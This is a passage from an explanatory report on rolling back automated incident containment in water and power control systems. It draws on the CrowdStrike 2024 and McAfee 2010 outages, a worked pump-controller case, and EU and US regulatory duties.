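Suppose a response script is meant to disable the engineering account, end its remote sessions and block new programs from being loaded onto the controller, but it crashes partway through. Running it again may add a second copy of the block. If staff later remove only one copy, the other stays in force, and an engineer still cannot load a repair. Running the undo script can be just as harmful. If somebody had disabled the account the week before because its password had leaked, the undo script would enable it again.

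Both scripts go wrong because they assume a starting state that nobody has checked. A safer script records the state before each step and the result afterwards. After a crash, staff compare those entries with the actual firewall and accounts, and undo only the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

Commands can also specify a result instead of a change. "Make sure exactly one rule with this number exists" has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, a property called idempotence. "Add a rule" lacks this property, as does "open the valve by another 10%", which opens the valve by 20% if it runs twice.

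The rule-engine prototype in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* avoids the problem by never replaying an interrupted action. It behaved as intended in both interrupted cases its developers tried, but two laboratory cases with a firewall are weak evidence of how it would handle a script that also has to move valves.

### Why a plant may have no earlier state to return to

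A physical process keeps changing while staff decide, so reversing an action does not return it to its earlier state the way restoring a file does. If the pumping station is isolated for three hours and the pump stops, the town draws 240 of the 400 cubic metres that the tank holds above its minimum. Reconnecting the station restores the settings from three hours earlier, but the water in the tank is now much lower.

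Restarting a pump also involves several steps in order. Staff may need to check that water is reaching the pump, set the valves, then start the pump gradually while watching the pressure, because a sudden start can send a damaging surge through the pipes. A script that restores every setting at once would skip these steps.

Restoring an earlier state may also restore the attacker's changes. If the utility keeps nightly backups for 30 days and an intruder arrived 40 days ago, every backup may include those changes. Suspicious activity at the larger Polish heat and power plant began nine months before the destructive attack, so even a six-month-old copy would have been suspect there. Restoring old passwords or firewall rules can also reopen the route the intruder used. The utility should therefore keep an offline copy of each approved controller program, record its hash at approval, and check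 the copy against that hash before loading it. Staff should first copy the controller's current contents, because loading the approved program destroys that evidence.

When staff cannot reach or trust the earlier state, they need a safe fallback, a different state that is known to be acceptable but usually provides less service. For the pump, a reversal would restore the earlier state by reloading the approved program and reconnecting the controller. A fallback would leave the controller disconnected while a technician runs the standby pump by hand. Staff can do this without knowing what an intruder changed, but it occupies a technician and cannot continue for weeks.

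Kang and colleagues require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action and a documented "minimum-risk fallback" for every high-impact one. The instructions must state what has to be true before and after the procedure, which other systems and permissions it needs, the order of recovery, and how to verify the result. In a plant, they should also state how long the fallback remains safe. Stopping the pump at night, for example, is safe for at most five hours.

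### How much evidence it takes to lift a block

The cost formula used to impose the block also seems to determine when to lift it. At a cost ratio of 1:8, the block is worthwhile while the probability of an attack is at least 11.1%. The estimate was 15%, so a new fact only about 1.4 times as common in false alarms as in attacks would be enough to justify lifting the block.

That is too easy, partly because containment hides evidence. If no new program reaches the controller for 20 minutes after the block, an intruder may have left or may have been unable to load one, so the lack of activity is weak evidence either way.

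Wrongly lifting a block can also do more harm than wrongly deciding not to act in the first place. An intruder who has been blocked knows that somebody noticed and may do as much damage as possible once the block is lifted. If this changes the ratio to 1:30, the threshold falls to 3.2%, and staff need evidence about five times as common in false alarms as in attacks before lifting the block. After a confirmed intrusion, they should also remove the intruder's access and check the controller's program before lifting it. Containment should then have a scheduled review instead of an automatic expiry, because expiry lifts a block without any new evidence.

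Staff need less evidence to lift a containment when the containment itself is becoming dangerous. If a needless isolation of the pumping station would do half as much harm as a missed attack (a ratio of 1:2), isolating it requires an attack probability of at least 33.3%. A needless isolation does more harm as the tank empties, and if the ratio reaches 1:1, the threshold rises to 50%. Staff who still suspect an attack by then should move to the fallback and run the pump by hand, which keeps the tank from emptying while the station stays isolated.

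### Releasing a detector change in stages

A detector change is easiest to reverse before it has reached every machine. In a staged release, often called a canary release (unrelated to canary files), a small group of machines receives the change first. If that group shows no problems after a set time, the change goes to progressively larger groups.

In parallel running, the old and new detectors process the same traffic, but staff act only on the old one's alerts and examine every case where the two results differ. Vallabhaneni and colleagues designed their software to run experimental models alongside the active one in this way. Each model has a version number, and an administrator can return to an earlier version by changing one setting. In testing, a new version must also meet a minimum detection rate on recorded attacks.

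The saved version has to contain everything that affects an alert, including the model, threshold, calibration tables, suppression rules and the software that prepares the model's inputs. If engineers restore the pump detector's old model but leave a new threshold of 91 in place, the 02:14 alert, which scored 90, will not appear.

Neither method will reveal many missed attacks at a small utility. With 3.8 real alerts a year, a two-week trial would include about 0.15 real alerts on average. The trial can reveal crashes and extra false alarms, but staff still need the tests on held-out attacks.

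A detector run only for observation can also cause harm if it shares a machine with something important, as happened on a very large scale in July 2024.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells software called a sensor that watches for attacks on a computer and can stop them. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows sensors an update meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the faulty update at 05:27, 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems had entered reboot loops by then.

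CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule, introduced in February, that had 21 fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Developers did not notice because their tests, and the first rules they released, accepted anything in field 21, so the sensor never needed to read it. One of the two new rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field. The program that checked rules before release passed it because the program was written to expect 21 values. When a sensor tried to read the missing value, it read beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

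The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer, and it loads early during startup. Withdrawing the faulty file from CrowdStrike's servers protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had, because the sensor had already saved the file to disk. A machine that kept crashing might not stay connected long enough to receive a correction.

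CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says customers and partners brought many systems back within hours. The rest took much longer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its earlier level on 24 July, nearly six days after the withdrawal, and about 99% on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

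These percentages make the repair look faster than it was, because they include computers that never crashed. If a quarter of the computers had crashed, having 97% of sensors online would mean 12% of the crashed computers were still down. A sensor could also be online before the hospital or airline using the computer had resumed normal service.

The sensors crashed while reading a rule. They did not mistake harmless activity for an attack and block it, so the incident was not a false-alarm containment. Kang and colleagues make the same distinction and cite the outage only as an example of security software disrupting services. The outage is good evidence that a fast withdrawal may leave most of the repair still to do, but it does not show how often automated containment goes wrong.

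A staged release would probably have limited the damage. Computers crashed soon after the sensor loaded the file, so a small first group would have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules did not go through those stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

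CrowdStrike has since begun releasing new rules to a canary group first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each stage. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules. Delaying rules leaves computers without the newest detections for longer, but a water utility could reasonably accept a delay of some hours on its control-room computers in most cases, and make an exception when similar utilities are under attack.

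### McAfee, April 2010

McAfee's antivirus software caused a smaller outage by responding to a false alarm with containment. On 21 April 2010 the company released virus definition file 5958, which misidentified svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run, as the virus W32/Wecorl.a. The error affected Windows XP with Service Pack 3. When the software deleted or quarantined the program, computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections.

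McAfee released the file at 6 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement that Krebs on Security (2010) quotes. By 10:56 a.m., when the site published the statement, McAfee had removed the file from its download servers for corporate users. It issued a corrected file, 5959, the same day.

The new file corrected the detector, but McAfee warned in a support article, reproduced in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), that affected customers still had to replace or restore svchost.exe. A separate file that suppressed the false detection did not repair the computers either. McAfee then released a repair tool, which staff had to carry to each computer on a USB stick or similar device. The tool first suppressed the detection, then looked for a good copy of svchost.exe in two Windows folders and, if it found none there, in quarantine. Staff then restarted the computer and installed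 the corrected definitions.

The faulty detection should be corrected before the program is restored, because it could otherwise quarantine the program again. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, likewise told users to install the corrected definitions before running any scan.

Many companies used a central McAfee tool to distribute definitions to all their computers. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reported that this tool appeared to have spread the faulty file faster but could not reverse the update, because the affected machines were no longer on the network. One administrator repaired some computers remotely with a script that ran as they started, which worked only if svchost.exe was still in place. Another reader wrote that a test group at their organisation received definitions before everyone else,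 and that this had worked well.

AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010) reports that McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment and first estimated that the error had affected less than half of one per cent of its consumer and business accounts. One business account may cover thousands of computers, so this figure may greatly understate how many machines were affected. Hospitals and universities were among those reporting trouble.

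The alerts needed correcting too, because logs on the affected computers recorded an infection that had never happened. An organisation would have had to relabel each of these alerts as a "false positive" before training a model on the logs or using them to count infections.

### Withdrawing labels

A wrong label can outlast its alert, because engineers use labels to train models, set thresholds and write suppression rules. To withdraw it, they need versioned label sets. Each version is a fixed list of alerts with their verdicts, reasons and authors, and engineers record which version each model or rule used.

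Suppose an analyst at the water utility wrongly labels 30 night-time repairs "false positive" during May and June. Engineers train model 3.3 on the labels available on 1 June and model 3.4 on those available on 1 July. A reviewer discovers the mistake on 10 July. A rollback would have to go back to model 3.2, because the training data for 3.3 already included the wrong labels from May.

The engineers switch back to 3.2, mark the 30 labels as withdrawn without deleting them, and create a corrected set. They then trace everything that used the old sets, including suppression rules, calibration tables and any language-model agent's instructions. They usually cannot remove the effect of one label from a trained model, so they train a new model on the corrected set and test it before release.

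The utility must also look for missed alerts. Models 3.3 and 3.4 gave night-time writes lower scores, so an attack in those weeks may have raised no alert. Engineers can run the stored traffic through model 3.2 and examine any new alerts. If the utility keeps traffic for only 30 days, however, it has already deleted the first nine days of June and cannot check them.

Switching back to the old model takes minutes, and that model can protect the plant while staff trace the labels, which may take weeks. There is therefore little reason to rush the relabelling and risk a second round of mistakes.

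### Measuring recovery

Kang and colleagues define recovery completion time as the interval from the start of a rollback to the restoration of a safe state:

$$\mathrm{RCT}=t_{\text{safe}}-t_{\text{start}}$$

The measure leaves out the time people take to notice a problem and decide on a rollback, so the record should give those times separately. When a rollback covers many machines, the record should also state how long each share of them took to restore. "Half within four hours, 99% within ten days" is more useful than one average, since the last few machines may be the ones that run the plant.

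Their framework also checks the pass rate of rollback rehearsals but gives no formula for it. A reasonable definition is

$$\text{rehearsal pass rate}=\frac{\text{rehearsals that restored the agreed state in time and passed every check}}{\text{all rehearsals started}}$$

Abandoned rehearsals stay in the denominator, or the rate will improve whenever staff give up on a difficult one.

A perfect rate from a few rehearsals may mean little. If the utility rehearses once a quarter and passes all four times in a year, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is still 53%. After 20 passes in a row, it is 14%. Kang and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the software loses its authority to act after one failed or late rehearsal until a retest succeeds. This suits a utility with too few rehearsals for a reliable rate, but it may tempt staff to rehearse only easy cases.

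Rehearsals should include the failure that would make the rollback difficult. In 2010, a company that practised removing a bad definition file through McAfee's central tool would probably have succeeded every time, because its computers, unlike those hit by the real faulty file, would still have been on the network. The utility should sometimes rehearse with the network link down, at night, and without the person who wrote the instructions.

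In the design by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, an AI agent writes a reversal script for every action it proposes, which an analyst can run with one click. That should save time on simple blocks. But analysts can't rehearse a script in advance if the agent writes it during the incident, and the researchers tested detection and speed but not whether the scripts work. The utility would do better to write and rehearse its scripts beforehand and let the agent fill in only the address and the time.

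### The pump controller's rollback

The on-call engineer works for the utility's maintenance contractor. When Reid calls her back at 02:41, she confirms the emergency repair. Reid now knows who is doing the work but not exactly what the controller contains, because nobody has yet compared its program with the approved copy.

Marsh and Reid decide not to wait for that comparison. At 02:22 nobody was known to need access to the controller, but now a pump keeps cutting out and an engineer is waiting to fix it. If needlessly keeping the block is now half as bad as wrongly lifting it, the block is justified only when the probability of an attack is at least 33.3%. They complete the seventh part of the decision record:

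| Rollback | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Contractor's emergency repair confirmed by call-back, 02:41. |
| Ordered by | Helen Marsh, with Tom Reid's agreement. |
| Saved state | Firewall rules copied before the block at 02:23. |
| Steps | 02:44 Marsh opens a maintenance window for this engineer. 02:45 Reid removes the one blocking rule. |
| Check | 02:47 The rule has gone, the other rules match the saved copy, and the control room can see and stop the pump. |
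| Recovery completion time | Three minutes. |
| Fallback | Start the standby pump and keep the controller blocked. |
| Still to do | Search the 03:00 logs. Compare the program at the controller. |
| Beyond recovery | Up to 22 minutes of repair time. The program loaded at 02:14, once the engineer replaces it. |

Reid removes one rule instead of restoring the whole saved configuration, in case a colleague has changed something else since 02:23. The block would have expired at 02:53 anyway, so removing it at 02:45 saves eight minutes. It also ensures that somebody checks the result, which letting the block expire would not have done.

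The engineer loads her second version at 02:49 and the pump stops cutting out. This overwrites the program from 02:14, so the technician's comparison at 03:40 covers only the second version. The workstation may still have a copy of the first, but that is weaker evidence, because an intruder on the workstation could have altered it.

The detector itself needs no rollback, since nobody changed it. Several alerts and labels do need another look:

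| To reopen | Current entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 02:14 alert | Undetermined | The repair explains it, but the new verdict stays provisional until Monday. |
| The firewall's alert about the engineer's second attempt | "Malicious", set automatically | The attempt was part of the same repair and must not enter training data as an attack. |
| Alerts about the controller closed between 02:23 and 02:45 | Closed because the block was active | That reason ended with the block. |
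| Earlier night-time logic writes | False positive | Some may have been repairs with late paperwork, which are benign true positives. |
| The share of false alarms with no work order | 10%, a staff estimate | This repair is the first counted case. |

The last row may matter most for future alerts, because the 15% estimate depended heavily on that guess. If the utility counts missing work orders for a year and finds 20 among 200 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the share is about 7% to 15%. The next analyst who finds no work order at 02:20 could then start from a measured figure, though a figure for night-time repairs alone would take longer to collect.

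## What laws and official guidance require

None of the main EU or US texts requires a record with all seven parts. The records a utility must keep depend on where it operates and what it supplies. European water companies must report serious incidents within legal deadlines, and many American power companies will have to monitor traffic inside their control networks. American water companies have few federal duties concerning alerts. Most government publications about AI in plants are advisory.

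### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published the official guidance closest to this subject. It is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in OT. Its worked example is a system that predicts generator failures, so a utility has to adapt the advice to intrusion alerts.

The agencies say people remain responsible for safety whatever tools they use, and want operators and engineers involved in critical decisions. If AI only makes recommendations, staff can put these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes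 in the plant's state to decide when a person should step in.

Software that blocks traffic to a pump controller fits neither description neatly. It changes a firewall rather than the pump, but a badly written blocking rule can stop the operator from controlling the pump. A utility should probably treat the software as active control, since the agencies' main concern is physical harm.

The guidance also calls for logs that let people trace AI decisions and that give the AI its own identity, distinct from any user's or machine's. In the generator example, the log records the system's inputs, outputs and times. Such a log would not record what Helen Marsh had read when she approved the block.

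Owners should also know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the "base rate of true positives", which seems to mean how often the system correctly detects something, not the share of all events that are attacks. The water utility can expect 200 false alarms a year and 3.8 real ones, a ratio of about 53 to 1. A supplier could truthfully say that the same detector raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless sessions.

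The agencies want owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety falls too low, but they suggest no figures. The utility faces only about four attacks a year, so it can't rely on missed attacks to tell whether its anomaly model has deteriorated. It could instead return to fixed rules if the model misses a staged attack that it used to catch, or if alerts rise from four a week to 20. The agencies also recommend planning how to bypass a failed AI system and negotiating contracts that let the operator disable AI features. Without that right, the utility might be unable to return to fixed rules when it needs to.

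The agencies suggest that operators request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, but they call it an "open question" whether explainability tools would be adequate for OT. Their doubt is reasonable, since SHAP produces an explanation for a score whether or not the score is correct.

### Does the EU AI Act cover an intrusion detector?

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk categories, but point 2 of Annex III limits this category to AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals are not on this list, although the Act covers some AI in medical devices separately.

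Article 3 of the 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. This largely excludes intrusion detectors, which the second half of the definition might otherwise cover because a missed attack could damage a pump. The recital lists a system that monitors water pressure as an example of a component that may qualify.

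The utility's detector is almost certainly not high-risk, because its only purpose is to find intrusions. Some doubt remains about products that also stop attacks from spreading. A recital helps people interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a lawyer could argue that software able to cut off a pump endangers property whatever its purpose. This argument seems fairly weak, because the high-risk category depends on intended use and lawmakers specifically considered security tools.

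| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that only raises security alerts | Almost certainly not | Its sole purpose is cybersecurity |
| The same detector with automatic blocking | Probably not | Its purpose is unchanged, but a fault could affect the pump |
| Model that detects intrusions and also shuts down an overheating pump | Probably | It performs a safety function as well |
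| Rules written entirely by people | Probably not | Simple rules of this kind generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI |
| Monitoring tool intended to assess employees' conduct | Probably | The Act has a separate high-risk category for employment |

The European Commission's guidance on classification might settle the doubtful cases, but Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called it a draft in November 2026. Under the draft, the classification of employment software depends partly on how much the AI actually influences a decision, and software can remain high-risk even when a person formally makes the decision. If the Commission reasons the same way about infrastructure, a utility could not avoid the duties just by adding an approval button.

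Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* explains that every provider and deployer of an AI system, even a low-risk detector, must take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. Lawmakers weakened this duty in 2026; it previously required providers and deployers to ensure sufficient literacy. A utility could sensibly comply by training analysts and operators in the detector's error rates.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also regulates detectors as products, listing intrusion detection and prevention systems among those that need stricter security checks. Its main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027 and concern the security of the product, not how a utility decides on an alert.

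### The postponed duties

Lawmakers have delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

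A high-risk system already in use when the Act's rules for such systems start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. A utility that retrains its model every quarter may not know whether a new version counts as a significant design change. The 2024 text requires high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, which could affect a publicly owned waterworks.

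Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lives, to help people identify risks and monitor the systems. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A waterworks system's log might therefore comply without including the threshold or measurements behind an alert.

Both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is a short time for an investigation, since a six-month archive at the larger Polish heat and power plant would have lost the first three months of suspicious activity. Mondaq also notes that the EU's AI Office has a five-year limitation period for the cases it handles, and advises companies to consider this when deciding how long to keep logs.

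Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks, and how to interpret its output. These instructions would help an analyst fill in the information limits and confidence entries, but they describe the product in general and cannot include the fact that one sensor had failed on a particular Sunday.

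Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The experiments with security analysts suggest that awareness of automation bias alone may not be enough to catch the AI's mistakes. Stopping a detector does not remove a firewall rule it has already created, so the utility would still need a rollback procedure.

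Article 15 is the Act's closest provision to a requirement for the feedback part of the record. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased output influences later input. This applies to a detector that trains on its own alert closures, if the detector is high-risk. The article does not require anyone to distinguish benign true positives from false positives.

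### NIS2 and incident handling

For a European utility, the NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) matters more than the AI Act because it applies whether or not the detector uses AI. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. The directive covers suppliers of drinking water, energy, transport and health care, but generally excludes small organisations.

Article 21 requires these organisations to take proportionate security measures, including incident handling, backups, disaster recovery and access control. Under Article 20, their management must approve and oversee these measures, and can be held liable for failures. Management therefore has to approve the policy behind an action boundary, but not each firewall rule.

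Article 23 sets deadlines for reporting incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage. If the water utility had learned at 03:40 on Sunday that an intruder had changed the pump's logic and could cut off the town's water, it would have had to send an early warning by 03:40 on Monday and a fuller notification by 03:40 on Wednesday. A final report, with the likely cause and the measures taken, would be due within a month of that notification.

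The 24-hour reporting deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of a significant incident, but the directive does not specify how probable an incident must be before the organisation counts as aware of it. An estimated 15% chance, when nobody has yet read the program, is probably not enough. A decision record that gives the time of each change of verdict would let the utility show when its staff knew enough to report.

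A false alarm may also have to be reported if the response does serious harm. NIS2 defines an incident by damage to data or services and does not require an attacker. If staff needlessly isolated the pumping station and the town lost its water, the outage could arguably qualify. In the early warning, the organisation indicates whether it suspects a malicious cause, and in this case it might report that its own containment caused the outage.

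Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets more detailed rules for some digital businesses. It binds managed security providers, so it may apply to a SOC that a utility hires, though it does not bind water companies directly. These providers must monitor and log activity in a way that minimises both false positives and false negatives, and must record how they respond to incidents. The regulation sets no acceptable error rate, and a provider can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

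### American power-grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards, known as CIP, for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, they become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They grade control systems as high, medium or low impact according to how much their loss could harm the grid.

In June 2025 FERC approved CIP-015-1, the first CIP standard on monitoring traffic inside control networks. Companies must collect network data, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it to decide what to do next. The standard covers high-impact systems and medium-impact systems with external network connections. Control centres must comply by 1 October 2028, and other sites by 1 October 2030. FERC also told NERC to extend the standard to certain access-control and monitoring systems outside the protected network.

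Companies must protect the monitoring data from unauthorised deletion or change, but they only have to keep data about an anomaly until they finish acting on it. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert, the company may therefore be allowed to delete the traffic data that could later reveal the mistake. A company that wants to audit closed alerts or rerun an older model needs to keep the data longer than the standard requires.

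Three older standards address other parts of the record. CIP-007 requires companies to log security events such as failed logins and, for many systems, to keep the logs for at least 90 days. For high-impact systems, staff must also review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days to look for incidents they missed. CIP-008 requires an incident response plan that defines roles and is tested regularly. CIP-009 requires recovery plans and a process for preserving evidence of an incident's cause, as long as this does not delay recovery. Preserving evidence and restoring service conflicted at the smaller Polish plant, where staff erased their controllers' logs when they restored service.

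CIP-010 requires companies to authorise and document changes to the software on their most important systems. It focuses on software versions, open ports and patches, and does not explicitly mention detection thresholds or training labels. A company might therefore document a software update but keep no record of the labels that changed the detector's behaviour.

None of these standards applies to an American water utility. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their electronic systems and prepare emergency plans, but not to record individual alerts. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to the states' routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the measure that October after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

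### NIST's controls and incident guide

US federal agencies must choose security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, which is voluntary for private utilities. Two of its optional controls closely match the action boundary and the approval entry.

SI-4(7) covers automatic responses to suspicious events. The organisation decides whom the system notifies and which "least-disruptive actions" it takes to stop the event. For the pump alert, the least disruptive action might be the block on new programs. The control does not specify which action is least disruptive, so people who know the process have to decide.

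AC-3(2) requires two people to authorise certain commands. NIST recommends considering the danger of this requirement where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. For the water utility, this guidance supports requiring two approvals to isolate the station but not to stop a pump that is running dry.

NIST includes neither control in its standard sets for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so even a federal agency may not have to use them. An overlay in the 2023 OT guide adapts the catalogue to plants and warns that monitoring tools must not impair the process. Where a plant can't lock accounts after repeated failed logins, the overlay suggests recording the attempts and alerting security staff instead. It also adds a control on fail-safe procedures, partly so that organisations document how they chose their responses to failures.

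NIST published its incident-response guide, SP 800-61r3, in April 2025 to replace the 2012 edition. The guide recommends that investigators record their actions and preserve the integrity and origin of those records. It also recommends that staff check backups before restoring from them and confirm that restored systems work normally. These recommendations cover much of the rollback entry, but the guide is written for organisations in general and does not explain how to safely restart equipment such as a pump.

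NIST is likely to revise SP 800-61 again. It announced the planned update in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. For the update, NIST is considering one part on cyberattacks that involve AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It may also revise its guide to managing logs.

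### The Cyber AI Profile is still a draft

NIST is also preparing guidance on AI and cybersecurity. It published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. One of the profile's three areas is the use of AI for defence, which includes intrusion detection. NIST planned to publish the next draft in 2026, but in mid-November the project's web page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft.

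The clearest sign of what may come next is NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which the agency wrote for a public meeting on 5 May after receiving more than 1,400 comments. It proposes adding advice on AI agents to selected parts of the profile. Some of the suggested topics match the decision record closely:

- policies on how much an agent may do alone, with human review of irreversible or high-risk actions
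- a separate identity for each agent, with no shared login
- tamper-resistant logs that link an agent's actions to the request and any approval
- rollback, and a test that the correction worked before staff switch the agent back on

These are topics for discussion, and NIST has not adopted them. The essay also suggests "fail-closed behavior where appropriate", meaning that a system refuses access or action when something goes wrong. "Where appropriate" matters in a plant because a firewall that blocks everything when it fails could leave the control room unable to monitor a pump.

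### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets stricter rules for AI that federal agencies use in important decisions. AI is "high-impact" if its output is the principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on areas such as safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of dams and electricity grids. They had a year to introduce testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training and human oversight for high-impact AI.

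The memorandum's rules probably do not cover a detector that only alerts analysts at a federal dam, because the analysts' investigation is the main basis for any action. The rules would probably apply if the software could isolate the dam's controllers by itself. Private and city-owned utilities are not federal agencies, so the memorandum does not bind them.

### Duties and gaps for each part of the record

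In the table, the AI Act entries apply only to high-risk systems and only from the postponed dates. The CIP entries apply only to the grid systems that each standard covers.

| Part | Binding | Advice | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | AI Act: automatic event logs. CIP-007: logs of security events. | CISA: log inputs, outputs and times. | A duty to keep the raw observation, the rule or model version and the harmless explanations together |
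| Information limits | AI Act: instructions describe foreseeable risks. | CISA: know when the AI may fail. | The gaps that affected one particular alert |
| Confidence | AI Act: instructions state the system's accuracy. | CISA: compare false positives with true ones. | A calibrated probability of a clearly defined event |
| Action boundary | NIS2: incident handling. CIP-008: a response plan. | SP 800-53: take the least disruptive action. | Limits for named equipment, and the longest safe wait |
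| Approval | AI Act: competent human oversight. NIS2: management approves security measures. | SP 800-53: two approvals for chosen actions. NIST: log approvals. | What the approver saw, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Feedback | AI Act: control of biased feedback. CIP-007: regular review of logs. | SP 800-53: use normal traffic patterns to tune monitoring. | Separate verdicts for authorised activity and detector errors |
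| Rollback | NIS2: backups and recovery. CIP-009: recovery plans. AI Act: a way to stop the system safely. | CISA: thresholds for leaving AI. NIST: test the correction before restarting an agent. | Withdrawal of wrong labels and of the models trained on them |

### Should the record be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty to keep records is that it would make responsibility traceable. After a wrongful shutdown, the detector's supplier may have the model version, while the SOC has the alert and the control room has the approval. If any of them can decide not to keep its part, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model, the rule or the person was at fault. The organisation that handled an alert badly also has the strongest reason not to keep a good record. Kang and colleagues go further, proposing conditions that organisations would have to meet to show they had taken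 due care with automated containment.

Voluntary guidance may still acquire some legal force. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may treat NIST's profile as a benchmark for reasonable practice. This is a law firm's forecast about a preliminary draft. If it proves right, a utility would learn what its record should have contained only after an incident, so a short, explicit legal duty would be fairer.

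Opponents of further rules worry most about speed. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and AI agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. An operator who must fill in seven sections before stopping a pump could let it run dry. Keeping a record need not cause this delay, because software can store the time, model version, command and approver's identity as the action happens, and staff can add their reasons later that day.

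Box-ticking is harder to prevent. An inspector can easily check that every alert has an entry under "information limits", but not whether the analyst looked for gaps. If the entry is compulsory for all alerts, people will probably start writing "none known". Staff who expect punishment may also leave out their doubts, which are often the most useful part for the next reader. A small utility could also spend money on compliance that it needed for an on-call engineer at night.

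The number of alerts also limits how much staff can record about each one. At 20 minutes each, full records for the water utility's 204 alerts would take 68 hours a year, which seems bearable, but nobody could write them for the 1.9 million alerts that Sophos's software closed. A sensible rule would require a full record only when staff or software take containment action in a plant, or close an alert about a new program in a controller. An automatic log and a random audit should be enough for other alerts.

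Inspectors could test the records by choosing a few old cases and asking an analyst from outside the utility to reconstruct each decision. This would expose empty entries such as "none known" more reliably than checking that every field is filled in. Regulators could also adapt a rule from CIP-008, which requires companies to document where they departed from their response plan during an incident. Under a similar rule, Marsh could stop a pump at once if she thought it was running dry, then explain why she had not waited for a second approval.
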